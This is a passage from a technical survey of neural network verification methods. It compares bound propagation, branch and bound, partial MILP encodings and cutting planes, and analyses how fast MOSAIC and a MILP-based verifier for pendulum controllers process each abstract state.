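Cutting the region at x = 0 makes the triangle bounds for f exact. Between −1 and 0, both neurons are off and f is 0. Between 0 and 1, the first neuron is on and outputs x. The second neuron is still unstable. Its upper line is 0.5x, so f is at least x − 0.5x, which is never negative here. Its lower lines are 0 and x − 0.5, so f is at most 0.5. A single cut at x = 0.5 would also be enough. With cuts at both points, no neuron is unstable in any piece.

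Here are the ranges that each method gives for f, combining the results from all pieces:

| Method | No cut | Cut at 0 | Cuts at 0 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Linear bounds, λ = 0 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Zonotopes | −0.5 to 0.875 | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Linear bounds, best λ | −0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Triangle | −0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

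Intervals remain loose even where every neuron is stable. For inputs between 0.5 and 1, f is always 0.5, but interval arithmetic subtracts a range of 0 to 0.5 from a range of 0.5 to 1, which gives a range of 0 to 1. Cutting this input range into pieces of width w narrows the result to between 0.5 − w and 0.5 + w. To prove that f never exceeds 0.6 here, a verifier would need five pieces with intervals but only one with the triangle.

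A verifier that keeps splitting the undecided pieces is using branch and bound, much like a MILP solver, but it uses faster-to-compute bounds instead of solving a linear program for each case. MOSAIC's repeated halving of boxes is a simple version of this procedure.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that input splitting works with any activation function. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every side of a box gives 4 pieces for a pendulum with two state variables, 4,096 for an aircraft with twelve, and 2^784 for a digit image with 784 pixels. Many controllers read only a few variables, so input splitting is more practical for them than for image classifiers. The pieces are also boxes, so a verifier can treat each one as a new abstract state with its own successors.

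### Splitting on neurons

A verifier can instead branch on whether an unstable neuron is on or off, as a MILP solver does. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes this as far more efficient than input splitting when a network has many inputs.

Neuron splitting makes a loose method complete for ReLU networks. Each split fixes one unstable neuron as either active or inactive. Once all of them are fixed, the network is linear within that case, and a linear program over the case's constraints gives the exact answer. A network with n unstable neurons has at most 2^n such cases, so the search must end.

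Most searches end much earlier, because the bounds often decide a case while many of its neurons are still unstable. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes how fixing one neuron can also tighten the bounds on others enough to show that they no longer switch, so the verifier never has to split them. The order of the splits matters too, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that Planet had no rule for choosing which neuron to split next.

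Splitting the input range of a tanh or sigmoid neuron gives tighter bounds, but the activation function is still curved on each part of the range, so this guarantee does not apply.

### Clip-and-Verify

A verifier gains less from a split if it does not update its earlier bounds. Take the case in which the first neuron of f is off, so that x ≤ 0 and f equals minus the second neuron's output. The verifier already has an upper line for the second neuron, 0.25x + 0.25. There are three ways to continue:

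- If the verifier evaluates this line over the original region, up to x = 1, it finds only that f is at least −0.5.
- If it applies the constraint x ≤ 0 to the line, the bound improves to −0.25.
- If it also recalculates the second neuron's input range for x ≤ 0, it finds that this neuron is off too, and f is exactly 0.

Recalculating the hidden neurons' bounds in every case usually takes too much computation, so fast verifiers keep the ones they computed at the start. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduces two faster ways to update them, both using linear constraints that the verifier has already computed. After a neuron split, the verifier can turn the condition on that neuron into a constraint on the network's inputs. After an input split, it can use the linear bound on the output, which may already prove the property in part of the box, leaving only the rest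 to check.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to fit the constraint. For a constraint a·x + c ≤ 0 and an input x_i with a positive coefficient a_i, the new upper limit is

x_i ≤ (−c − m) / a_i

where m is the smallest value that the other terms of a·x can take in the box. Suppose that two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the constraint is x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5. Relaxed clipping then limits each input to 0.5. The verifier recalculates the hidden bounds over the smaller box using the linear functions it has stored, without another pass through the network. In one example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for new passes.

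The smaller box still contains the point (0.5, 0.5), which violates the constraint. Complete clipping removes such points by applying the constraint directly to each neuron's bound. To minimise a linear function a·x over a box subject to g·x + h ≤ 0, it finds the multiplier β ≥ 0 that gives the highest value of

the minimum over the box of a·x + β(g·x + h)

For any β, the minimum lies at a corner of the box and is easy to calculate. Plotted against β, these minima form connected straight segments with a single peak, so the program can find the best β by sorting the points where the segments meet. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In the example, complete clipping gives an upper bound of 0.5 on x1 + x2, while relaxed clipping gives 1. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round for this method and 2.47 seconds for the Gurobi solver with a limit of ten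 iterations. The average errors were similar, at 0.00085 and 0.0007.

They added both methods to alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and tested them on problems suited to input splitting. In the table, relaxed clipping includes a refinement that clips each half of a box separately after a cut:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
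|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 115 s, 142.3 million cases | 98 s, 66.4 million | 84 s, 5.3 million |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 281 s, 7.2 million cases | 150 s, 2.6 million | 169 s, 1.5 million |
| Networks used in computer systems | 1,581 s, 4.4 million cases | 1,166 s, 2.3 million | 2,846 s, 2.1 million |

More precision does not always save time, even among methods that need little compute. On the stability benchmark, complete clipping removed 96% of the cases, but each remaining case took about 20 times as long, so the total time fell by only 27%. On the computer-systems benchmark, it halved the number of cases but nearly quadrupled the time for each, which made the verifier slower overall.

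On harder problems, the verifier finished only with clipping. One task was to prove that a controller stabilises a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane. Alpha-beta-CROWN did not finish within three days without clipping, but it took about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. For a larger set of starting states, only complete clipping succeeded, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion cases.

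### Linear bounds against MILP in a control loop

Akinwande and colleagues compared the two approaches on whole control loops. Their verifier, CLIPPER, computes linear bounds on both the network and the equations of motion, and it can split on either. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify encode both parts as a MILP. These are the times in seconds for the four benchmarks that all three tools support:

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
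|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111.0 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 562.0 | 984.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 16,348.0 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

For the pendulum, whose specification is false, the times are for computing the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved the specification in the other three rows, so its looser bounds were precise enough there. The comparison is between whole tools, and CLIPPER also benefits from running many cases in parallel on a graphics processor, so the ratios do not isolate the effect of giving up exactness.

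The MILP tools did not support the competition's other eight benchmarks, seven of them because the controller was not a ReLU network. CLIPPER supported all eight and solved six.

### The precision ceiling

Better slopes cannot remove all the looseness. The triangle is the smallest convex shape around a ReLU's graph, so no method that relaxes each neuron separately, using only its total input, can be tighter. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

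They measured its effect by solving linear programs for every neuron to get the best bounds the triangle allows, which took more than 22 years of processor time across all their experiments. Some of the networks recognised handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table shows the percentage of test images for which each method failed to prove that the network's answer stays correct when every pixel may change slightly:

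| Training | Largest change per pixel | MILP | Best triangle bounds | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On images altered to mislead the network | 0.1 | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With linear bounds, for easier verification | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

With ordinary training, the best triangle bounds failed on about twice as many images as MILP, even though MILP had a limit of one hour per image. The gap was small for the network trained with verification in mind. A small region of a controller's state space may contain fewer unstable neurons than these image problems, which would also reduce the gap, but Salman and colleagues did not test controllers.

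The limit applies even to very simple functions. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network that computes max(x1, x2), the larger of two numbers, has exact triangle bounds on every box. The usual network for this function is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*).

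Splitting on the single neuron removes this error. If x1 ≤ x2, the network outputs x2, and otherwise it outputs x1, so the bound is 1 in both cases.

Input splitting reduces the error more slowly. In a square piece with sides of length w that touches the corner (1, 1), the triangle bound is 1 + w/2. Proving that the output never exceeds 1.1 takes ten pieces if the verifier keeps quartering the squares it has not yet settled. Proving that it never exceeds 1 is impossible this way, because the bound for the corner piece is always above 1. A verifier that relies on input splitting may therefore only be able to prove properties that the network satisfies with some margin.

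Some newer methods compute tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation without splitting. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses inequalities on a neuron's individual inputs, like those of Anderson and colleagues. In the example above, the inequality y ≤ 1 − x2, where y is the neuron's output, lowers the bound to 1. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) computes bounds tight enough to outperform leading branch-and-bound verifiers on its benchmarks before any splitting.

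These methods raise the limit but do not remove it. Mao and colleagues proved that any fixed convex relaxation, even one that treats several neurons together, has an arbitrarily large error on some ReLU network. They conclude that relaxations should be used only as one part of a complete method such as branch and bound.

Splitting can also take too long. Liao and colleagues tested alpha-beta-CROWN on a 500-neuron digit classifier that was not trained to be easy to verify. It verified 33% of the images with a limit of 10 seconds each and only 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds, while 50% remained undecided. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of neurons the verifier has to split, but the number it can process grows only in proportion to the time available. A full MILP encoding, which is exact, also verified only 40%, even with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

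## The case for combining the two

Bound propagation and MILP can fail on the same problems. On the 500-neuron digit classifier described above, alpha-beta-CROWN and a full MILP each left half of the images undecided. Liao and colleagues reduced this to 13% by combining the two methods. Their method averaged 46 seconds per image, compared with 6,100 for the full MILP. It encodes only the few neurons that most affect the answer exactly, using binary variables, and relaxes the others.

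### One binary variable instead of two

The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1, shows why this can work. Its true range is 0 to 0.5. These are the bounds when only some neurons have a binary variable and the triangle relaxation replaces the others:

| Neurons with a binary variable | Lower bound on f | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0.75 |
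| First only | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |

Each exact bound needs only one binary variable. To maximise f, the solver raises the first neuron's output as far as the constraints allow and lowers the second's. The lower edge of the triangle is the ReLU function itself, so relaxing a neuron causes no error when the solver is lowering its output, and only the first neuron needs a binary variable. To minimise f, the solver does the reverse, and only the second neuron needs one.

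### Partial MILP

In a larger network, most neurons affect the output through later layers, so it is harder to tell which ones need a binary variable. Liao and colleagues handle this layer by layer:

1. Compute bounds for the first hidden layer. Interval arithmetic is exact here if the input region is a box.
2. Take a neuron in the next layer and maximise its input with every earlier neuron relaxed. This is a single linear program.
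3. Score each unstable neuron in the earlier layers by how much its relaxation inflates that maximum.
4. Give binary variables to the neurons with the highest scores, relax the rest, and solve the resulting small MILP. Its maximum is a valid upper bound.
5. Do the same for the minimum and for every other neuron in the layer, then use the new bounds when moving on to the next layer.

The score depends on the solution of the linear program in step 2. For a neuron that feeds directly into the target with weight w, it is

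w × (the neuron's output in the solution − ReLU of its input in the solution)

Maximising f gives a solution at x = 0.5. The first neuron outputs 0.75 there instead of the correct 0.5, so its score is 0.25. The second neuron outputs the correct value, 0, so its score is 0. Giving the first neuron a binary variable lowers the upper bound by the same amount as its score, 0.25.

For a neuron two layers back, the method corrects the neuron's output and follows the change forward, checking whether each neuron in between is on or off in the solution. Liao and colleagues proved that the score never underestimates how much a binary variable for that neuron alone would improve the bound. Adding a binary variable only for a neuron with a score of zero therefore cannot improve the bound.

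On a 16,634-neuron classifier of small colour photographs, ten binary variables chosen by the new rule gave bounds as tight as 22 chosen by a rule adapted from branch and bound. An older rule, based on each neuron's weight and range, needed 24 variables to match four chosen by the new rule. Using 10 variables instead of 22 reduces the worst-case number of branches by a factor of 4,096.

### Many small problems instead of one large one

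A full MILP solves a few very large problems, while partial MILP solves small ones for almost every neuron. On the 500-neuron classifier, the problems for neurons in the second hidden layer had about 48 binary variables each, and those for neurons in the fifth had 6 to 9. For one image, the problems took 0.41 seconds on average and 1.87 seconds at most.

The next table shows how the number of binary variables affected the bounds on that network's third hidden layer for another image. A smaller average width means tighter bounds:

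| Binary variables | Time (seconds) | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 | 1.15 |
| 24 | 70.8 | 1.08 |
| 29 | 373.1 | 1.00 |
| 116 (the maximum) | 3,300 | 0.90 |

The first 24 binary variables gave 79% of the possible improvement in 2% of the time.

The complete verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs alpha-beta-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds and uses partial MILP only on images that are still undecided. Liao and colleagues tested it on 100 images per network. They also tested Refined β-CROWN, an earlier combination that uses full MILPs to bound as many of the early neurons as it can before starting branch and bound. The table shows the percentage of images left undecided and the average time per image:

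| Hidden neurons | alpha-beta-CROWN, 2,000-second limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5 layers) | 50%, 1,026 s | 13%, 92 s | 13%, 46 s |
| 1,000 (5 layers) | 46%, 930 s | 9%, 80 s | 8%, 71 s |
| 800 (8 layers) | 58%, 1,163 s | 21%, 102 s | 15%, 61 s |
| 1,600 (8 layers) | 54%, 1,083 s | 16%, 83 s | 8%, 78 s |
| 3,000 (6 layers) | 50%, 1,002 s | could not run | 10%, 402 s |
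| 16,634 (convolutional) | 20%, 373 s | could not run | 11%, 417 s |

On the two five-layer networks with results for both methods, the older combination decided almost as many images without selecting neurons. Most of the gain there came from using MILP to tighten the hidden neurons' bounds. Selection mattered more in deeper and larger networks, where solving a full MILP for every neuron took too long.

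A seventh network had 107,496 neurons and was trained to be easy to verify. On it, alpha-beta-CROWN decided every image in about two seconds, leaving none for partial MILP to resolve.

### Fewer binary variables in the last layer

Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, keep the encoding exact but remove binary variables that it doesn't need. They start from the identity

ReLU(z) = (z + |z|) / 2

and replace z with v − u and |z| with u + v, where u and v cannot be negative. If z = 3, the correct choice is v = 3 and u = 0, which gives |z| = 3. But v = 5 and u = 2 also satisfy v − u = 3, and they give |z| = 7. If the solver is minimising a positive multiple of u + v, it finds the correct choice without help. If it is maximising, it needs a binary variable to force either u or v to zero.

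A neuron in the last hidden layer needs a binary variable for only one of the output's two bounds, the maximum if its weight on the output is positive and the minimum if it is negative. Computing both bounds therefore takes half as many binary variables for that layer as the standard encoding. In earlier layers, |z| appears in the constraints instead of the objective, so every unstable neuron still needs a binary variable.

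Suppose a network has one hidden layer with ten unstable neurons. The standard encoding has up to 2^10 = 1,024 cases for each bound. If five neurons have positive weights and five have negative ones, the new encoding has up to 32 cases for each bound. With a split of two and eight, it has up to 4 for the maximum and 256 for the minimum. The worst case is therefore smallest when the signs are balanced, but Xu and colleagues have no evidence yet that such networks are faster to verify in practice.

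The comparison of the encodings used ten image classifiers, with 100 images each and a limit of 2,000 seconds. The new encoding reduced the average time by 10% to 34% on the images that each version finished, and by 2% to 24% with timeouts included. On seven hard images with a limit of 20,000 seconds, it reduced the time by 21% to 61%.

The verifier LayerABS extends the saving to deeper networks by treating each hidden layer in turn as the last one. It works in three stages. The first uses only linear bounds, the second encodes the last two layers exactly, and the third encodes the whole network exactly. On a network with six layers of 100 neurons, the first stage proved 32 of the 100 images safe and the second proved another 49. The third settled only two, and the verifier ran out of time on the other 17.

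On the same network, the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues averaged 925 seconds per image. LayerABS averaged 465 seconds with the standard encoding and 440 with the new encoding. Most of the speed-up therefore came from combining approximate and exact analysis in stages rather than from removing binary variables.

### Inequalities that link several neurons

A verifier can also tighten a relaxation without any binary variables, by adding inequalities that involve more than one neuron. Let y1 and y2 be the outputs of the two neurons in f. The relaxed minimum of −0.25 occurs where y1 = 0 and y2 = 0.25, which is impossible in the real network because y2 ≤ 0.5·y1. There are three cases to check:

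- If both neurons are off, both outputs are 0.
- If only the first is on, y2 is 0 and y1 is not negative.
- If both are on, the inequality becomes x − 0.5 ≤ 0.5x, which holds because x is at most 1.

Adding this inequality gives y1 − y2 ≥ 0.5·y1 ≥ 0, so the lower bound on f becomes exact.

Finding such inequalities for every group of neurons takes too long in a large network. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) finds them for only two or three neurons at a time. The method computes ordinary linear bounds, then estimates how much each neuron's relaxation loosens the bounds on the output, and selects neurons from the layer with the highest total. For each candidate inequality, it considers every on/off combination of the selected neurons and keeps the loosest bound, which is valid in all cases. A linear program then uses the new inequalities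 to tighten the bounds throughout the network.

The number of neurons has to stay small because the number of candidate inequalities grows quickly. Each family considered has 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou and tested it on 344 queries about digit classifiers, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per query:

| Version of Marabou | Queries solved | Average time per solved query |
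|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear bounds | 202 | 751 s |
| Inequalities for selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Inequalities for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

Adding the new inequalities for only selected neurons gave the best overall result, but it slowed the verifier on dozens of easy queries that ordinary bounds solve quickly. Marabou used the inequalities only once, before splitting cases, because recalculating them after each split would have taken too long. On one network with multiplication and softmax operations, the version with inequalities for nearly all neurons solved all 36 queries, while the selective version solved 29.

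Xu and colleagues compared their method, LayerABS, with PRIMA, an established verifier that uses multi-neuron inequalities. For this test they removed LayerABS's third stage, so neither method was complete. Both started from the same type of linear bounds and had a limit of 30 seconds for each MILP. LayerABS, which encodes the last layers exactly, verified one to seven more images per hundred than PRIMA and took 32% to 45% less time.

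### Cutting planes in bound propagation

The inequality y2 ≤ 0.5·y1 is a cutting plane, or "cut", which removes part of the relaxation but none of the real behaviour. MILP solvers generate cuts automatically from the requirement that some variables be whole numbers. One cut can link neurons in several layers.

In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues noticed that MILP solvers could quickly settle some queries on which the leading bound-propagation verifiers ran out of time. The solvers sometimes needed no branching because their cuts were so effective. The researchers therefore developed GCP-CROWN, a form of bound propagation that can use any linear cut.

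It gives each cut a multiplier β ≥ 0. For the lower bound on f, the method minimises

y1 − y2 + β(y2 − 0.5·y1)

The term in brackets is never positive in the real network, so adding it cannot raise the minimum above the true minimum. With β = 1, the expression becomes 0.5·y1, which is never negative, so the lower bound is 0. The verifier can search for a good β with gradient methods, as it can for the slopes of linear bounds.

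GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from CPLEX, a commercial MILP solver, which it uses with branching switched off. CPLEX runs on CPUs while bound propagation explores cases on a GPU and adds cuts as they arrive. The verifier examines the easiest cases first, so more cuts are available by the time it reaches the harder ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on three photograph classifiers with 100 queries each. These are the average times in seconds, with queries that ran out of time counted as 3,600:

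| Network | MILP with tight neuron bounds | Bound propagation without cuts | Bound propagation with cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 335.5 | 118.2 | 4.1 |
| Wide | 203.9 | 78.3 | 3.0 |
| Deep | 76.9 | 5.7 | 3.9 |

Cuts helped most on a few hard queries. On the base network, bound propagation without cuts averaged 118 seconds per query, but 108 of those seconds came from the 3% of queries that timed out. It averaged about 10 seconds on the rest.

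MILP solvers often can't produce useful cuts for very large networks before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, avoid this by deriving cuts from the verifier's own search. Suppose that the verifier has proved a property for every input that leaves neurons 1 and 3 both off. Any remaining violation must have at least one of them on, so the verifier can add

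z1 + z3 ≥ 1

where z1 and z3 are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". This cut excludes some real behaviour of the network, but only behaviour that the verifier has already proved safe. It can tighten the bounds in other cases even before the verifier splits on either neuron.

Cuts with fewer neurons exclude more cases, so the BICCOS method checks whether the proof still works without some of the splits. If neuron 3 being off is enough to prove the property, the cut becomes z3 ≥ 1. BICCOS also searches many shallow trees for cuts before the main search begins. It improved results on networks too large for a MILP solver to generate cuts.

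### What changes with a controller

Liao and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Shmuel and Katz tested their methods only on image classifiers. The closest experiments on controllers are those with *Clip-and-Verify*, but there Zhou and colleagues compared versions of bound propagation and did not give binary variables to selected neurons. The gains from partial MILP and SART on controllers are therefore unmeasured, and there are reasons to expect them to be smaller than on image classifiers.

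Controllers tend to have few inputs and few neurons. Zhang and colleagues left several such benchmarks out of their main tests, explaining that networks with few inputs need the input region to be split and that MILP solvers can handle small networks directly. If only five neurons are unstable in an abstract state, a full MILP has at most 32 cases, so ranking the neurons first helps little.

The number of queries is also much larger. Bacci and Parker's pendulum network has 64 neurons in its second hidden layer, so tightening both bounds of each neuron would take up to 128 small MILPs per abstract state. MOSAIC built about 160,000 abstract states, so the total could be about 20 million MILPs. Even at one millisecond each, they would take nearly six hours on a single processor core, compared with about 50 minutes for MOSAIC's whole analysis.

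A staged approach should be easier to adapt. A verifier could use linear bounds to find abstract states in which the controller always chooses the same action, and use MILP only for the others. For example, if linear bounds took 1 millisecond per state and settled 90% of the states, and a MILP took 100 milliseconds, the average would be 11 milliseconds per state.

Combining the two works less well for controllers that output a force or a probability. A query about an image classifier has a yes-or-no answer, so extra precision is useless once the bound is tight enough to prove the property. But when a controller outputs a force, any looseness in the computed range of that force carries over into the next step. Partial MILP could still help, since a few binary variables may tighten the range considerably.

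SART may suit some controllers better than the deep classifiers on which Xu and colleagues tested it. In a network with two equal hidden layers, the last layer holds half of the neurons, compared with a fifth in a network with five. If every neuron were unstable, SART would remove 25% of the binary variables needed for a pair of bounds in the two-layer network and 10% in the five-layer one. SART fits Bacci and Parker's 2022 method, which computes the minimum and maximum of each network output. It fits the 2021 joint encoding less well, because that encoding requires one action's output to exceed the others as a constraint, and Xu and colleagues' rules keep the binary variables in that constraint.

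Some of these methods, like the MILP tools in Akinwande and colleagues' comparison, are also limited in which activation functions they can handle. SART cannot encode smooth functions such as tanh exactly, and Zhang and colleagues developed their branch-and-bound method for ReLU networks. Shmuel and Katz's method does support smooth functions, and on a digit classifier that included sigmoid neurons, it solved 27 of 36 queries, compared with 18 for ordinary linear bounds.

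## How much time one abstract state takes

Bacci and Parker's two verifiers can be roughly compared on speed because both analysed pendulum controllers on a PC with four 4.2 GHz cores and 64 GB of memory. MOSAIC, the 2020 verifier based on a network abstraction, built about 3,200 abstract states per minute. The 2022 method, based on MILP, built between 21 and 242 per minute, depending on what counts as a state. Bacci's thesis compares these experiments.

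### How MOSAIC processes a state

MOSAIC keeps halving a box until its bounds on the network determine the action in every piece. If the search ends with p pieces, it has bounded the network over 2p − 1 boxes, because every cut replaces one box with two. A box well inside the region where the network chooses one action needs no cuts.

Interval arithmetic then gives the successors with very little computation. The actuators in Bacci and Parker's experiments are faulty, so each piece has two successors, one for a single push and one for a double push. One analysis of the network therefore produces two new abstract states.

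MOSAIC also stores the regions it has already analysed in an R*-tree, a data structure that can quickly find which stored boxes overlap a new one. When there is an overlap, MOSAIC looks up the actions there and runs the network analysis only on the rest of the new box.

The pendulum run took 50 minutes for about 160,000 states, or 19 milliseconds each. The pole on a cart took 30 minutes for about 75,000 states, or 24 milliseconds each. Bacci and Parker then refined the pendulum result by splitting starting regions 50 times, which raised the total to about 225,000 states. They don't specify whether the 50 minutes include this refinement. If so, the pendulum average was about 13 milliseconds per state.

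Faster software could probably have improved on these rates. The controllers had three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and computing linear bounds by substitution on a network of that size takes just under 600,000 multiplications. A single processor core can do that many in about a millisecond.

It is also unclear how MOSAIC computed its bounds in 19 milliseconds per box. Bacci and Parker name Planet's relaxation, which in its full form solves two linear programs per neuron. With 192 hidden neurons, MOSAIC would have to solve 384 linear programs per box in about 0.05 milliseconds each, which is too fast for an ordinary solver called from Python. Another chapter of the thesis credits a method by Weng and colleagues, which uses direct formulas instead of linear programs. MOSAIC may have used those formulas, or it may have found many of its answers in the R*-tree.

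### How the MILP method processes a state

The 2022 controllers give every action some chance of being chosen in every state, so splitting a region never rules one out. The verifier splits regions to narrow the range of probabilities instead. The user sets a threshold φ, the widest range allowed for any action, which was 0.5 for the pendulum. The method then works as follows:

1. Pick 1,000 random points in the region and run the network on each.
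2. If the sampled probabilities of any action differ by more than φ, split the region. The true range is at least as wide as the sampled one, so this decision needs no MILP.
3. Otherwise, use MILP to bound the network's score for every action, and convert these bounds into ranges of probabilities. If a range is wider than φ, split the region.
4. Once every range is narrow enough, compute a successor for each action.

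The method also uses the samples to choose where to cut. It sorts them along each direction of the template and tries a cut at every sample. A good cut leaves high probabilities on one side and low ones on the other. Bacci and Parker measure this with cross-entropy, the average over all samples of −log(p) on the "high" side and −log(1 − p) on the "low" side, where p is the sample's probability.

If four samples in a row have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, cutting in the middle gives a cross-entropy of 0.16, while cutting after the first sample gives 0.51, so the method chooses the middle cut. The full version also rescales the probabilities, gives rare values extra weight, and sets a minimum width for each piece because the search sometimes produces very thin slices. A bad cut wastes time but cannot cause a false proof, since the two pieces always cover the whole region.

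### From scores to probabilities

Step 3 has to turn separate bounds on the scores into bounds on the softmax probabilities. Let z_i be the score of action i, and suppose that the solver has found that it lies between l_i and u_i. The probability of action j is

p_j = e^(z_j) / (sum of e^(z_i) over all actions i)

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(z_j) gives

p_j = 1 / (1 + sum of e^(z_i − z_j) over the other actions i)

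The probability therefore rises with the action's own score and falls as any other score rises. Its upper bound combines the highest value of z_j with the lowest values of the others:

p_j ≤ e^(u_j) / (e^(u_j) + sum of e^(l_i) over the other actions i)

The lower bound uses l_j and the other actions' u_i.

For example, suppose the scores have these ranges over a region:

| Action | Lowest score | Highest score |
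|---|---|---|
| Push left | 1 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.5 |
| Push right | −1 | 0 |

The probability of a push to the left then lies between 0.51 and 0.84. This range is 0.34 wide, and the ranges for the other two actions are narrower, so the verifier would accept the region with φ = 0.5.

For the upper bound, the formula printed in both the 2022 paper and the thesis replaces each of the other actions' scores with 1 − l_i instead of l_i. In the example, this gives an "upper bound" of 0.42, which is below every probability the controller could have. Subtracting from 1 would make sense for the probabilities of two actions, which add up to 1, but scores don't have to add up to 1.

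The printed upper bound is too low whenever the other actions' lowest scores are all below 0.5. When they are all above 0.5, it is valid but loose. A lower bound built in the same way fails when the other actions' highest scores are above 0.5. The error may be only in the text, but if the software used the printed formula, the reported limits on the probability of failure could be too low. Correcting the formula requires no extra solver calls.

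A verifier could also get tighter ranges by using MILP to bound the differences z_i − z_j directly, since the formula for p_j depends only on these differences. Three actions form three pairs, so finding the minimum and maximum of every difference takes six MILPs, the same number as before. With two actions it takes two MILPs instead of four, and the resulting probability range is exact.

### Solver calls per state

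For a pendulum region that needs no splitting, the number of solver calls is:

| Purpose | Boxes | Octagons |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score of 3 actions | 6 | 6 |
| Successors for 3 actions, one call per face | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 18 | 30 |

Splitting a region adds more calls. If the verifier splits a region into p pieces, each piece needs its own six score calls and its own successors. The p − 1 larger regions split along the way need up to six calls each, or none if samples had already shown that their ranges were too wide. For boxes, the total is between 18p and 24p − 6 calls, or 72 to 90 for four pieces.

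The score calls contain the network, with up to 128 binary variables for its ReLU neurons. The successor calls need only the equations of motion, because every action is possible throughout the region. For the pendulum, their only binary variables come from the lookup table. The 2021 joint encoding needed both sets of variables in every successor call.

When the regions are boxes, a program can find the edges of a successor by computing the result for each cell of the table and taking the lowest and highest values. This would replace all 12 successor calls with simple arithmetic, leaving only the six score calls.

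### Comparing the rates

The 2022 method completed two pendulum runs, one with merging of regions and one without, both with boxes and a horizon of six steps. Both runs gave an upper limit of 0.057 on the probability of failure. For each run, Bacci and Parker report the number of distinct polyhedra (here, boxes) and the size of the resulting graph:

| Run | What is counted | Number | Minutes | Number per minute | MOSAIC's rate divided by this |
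|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | States in the model | 160,000 | 50 | 3,200 | 1 |
| MILP, no merging | Graph size | 16,695 | 69 | 242 | 13 |
| MILP, no merging | Polyhedra | 5,436 | 69 | 79 | 41 |
| MILP, merging | Graph size | 14,726 | 71 | 207 | 15 |
| MILP, merging | Polyhedra | 1,494 | 71 | 21 | 152 |

The gap is therefore between 13-fold and about 150-fold. MOSAIC's 160,000 is the size of its whole model, so the closest equivalent is probably graph size, which suggests a gap nearer 13-fold.

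The highest ratio is misleading because it leaves out 3,788 regions that the verifier computed in the run with merging and then merged into others. Including them gives 5,282 regions, or 74 per minute, close to the 79 per minute without merging. By this count, MOSAIC was about 43 times as fast.

The running times also give a rough idea of how long each solver call took. Without merging, the MILP method spent an average of 0.76 seconds per polyhedron. If each polyhedron needed 18 to 24 calls, a call took 32 to 42 milliseconds on average, including the time to build the problem and draw samples. If the successor calls took almost no time, the six score calls could have taken up to 127 milliseconds each.

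The average solver call thus took only about twice as long as MOSAIC's entire analysis of a state. Much of the gap in total time per state comes from the number of calls, so a method that makes fewer calls could be much faster even with the same solver.

### What else differed

The two pendulum experiments differed in more than the way they analysed the network:

| | MOSAIC (2020) | MILP method (2022) |
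|---|---|---|
| Controller | Deterministic | Probabilistic |
| Actions | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden layers of 64 neurons | 3 | 2 |
| Weights in the network | 8,448 | 4,416 |
| Result needed from the network | Which action it chooses | Range of probabilities for each action |
| Equations of motion | Interval arithmetic | MILP with a lookup table |
| Time steps completed | 7 | 6 |

Most of these differences favour MOSAIC. MOSAIC only has to determine the sign of a number, while the MILP method has to compute a range. The third action adds two score calls and four successor calls per box. Network size favours the MILP method, since MOSAIC's network had almost twice as many weights and 64 more hidden neurons.

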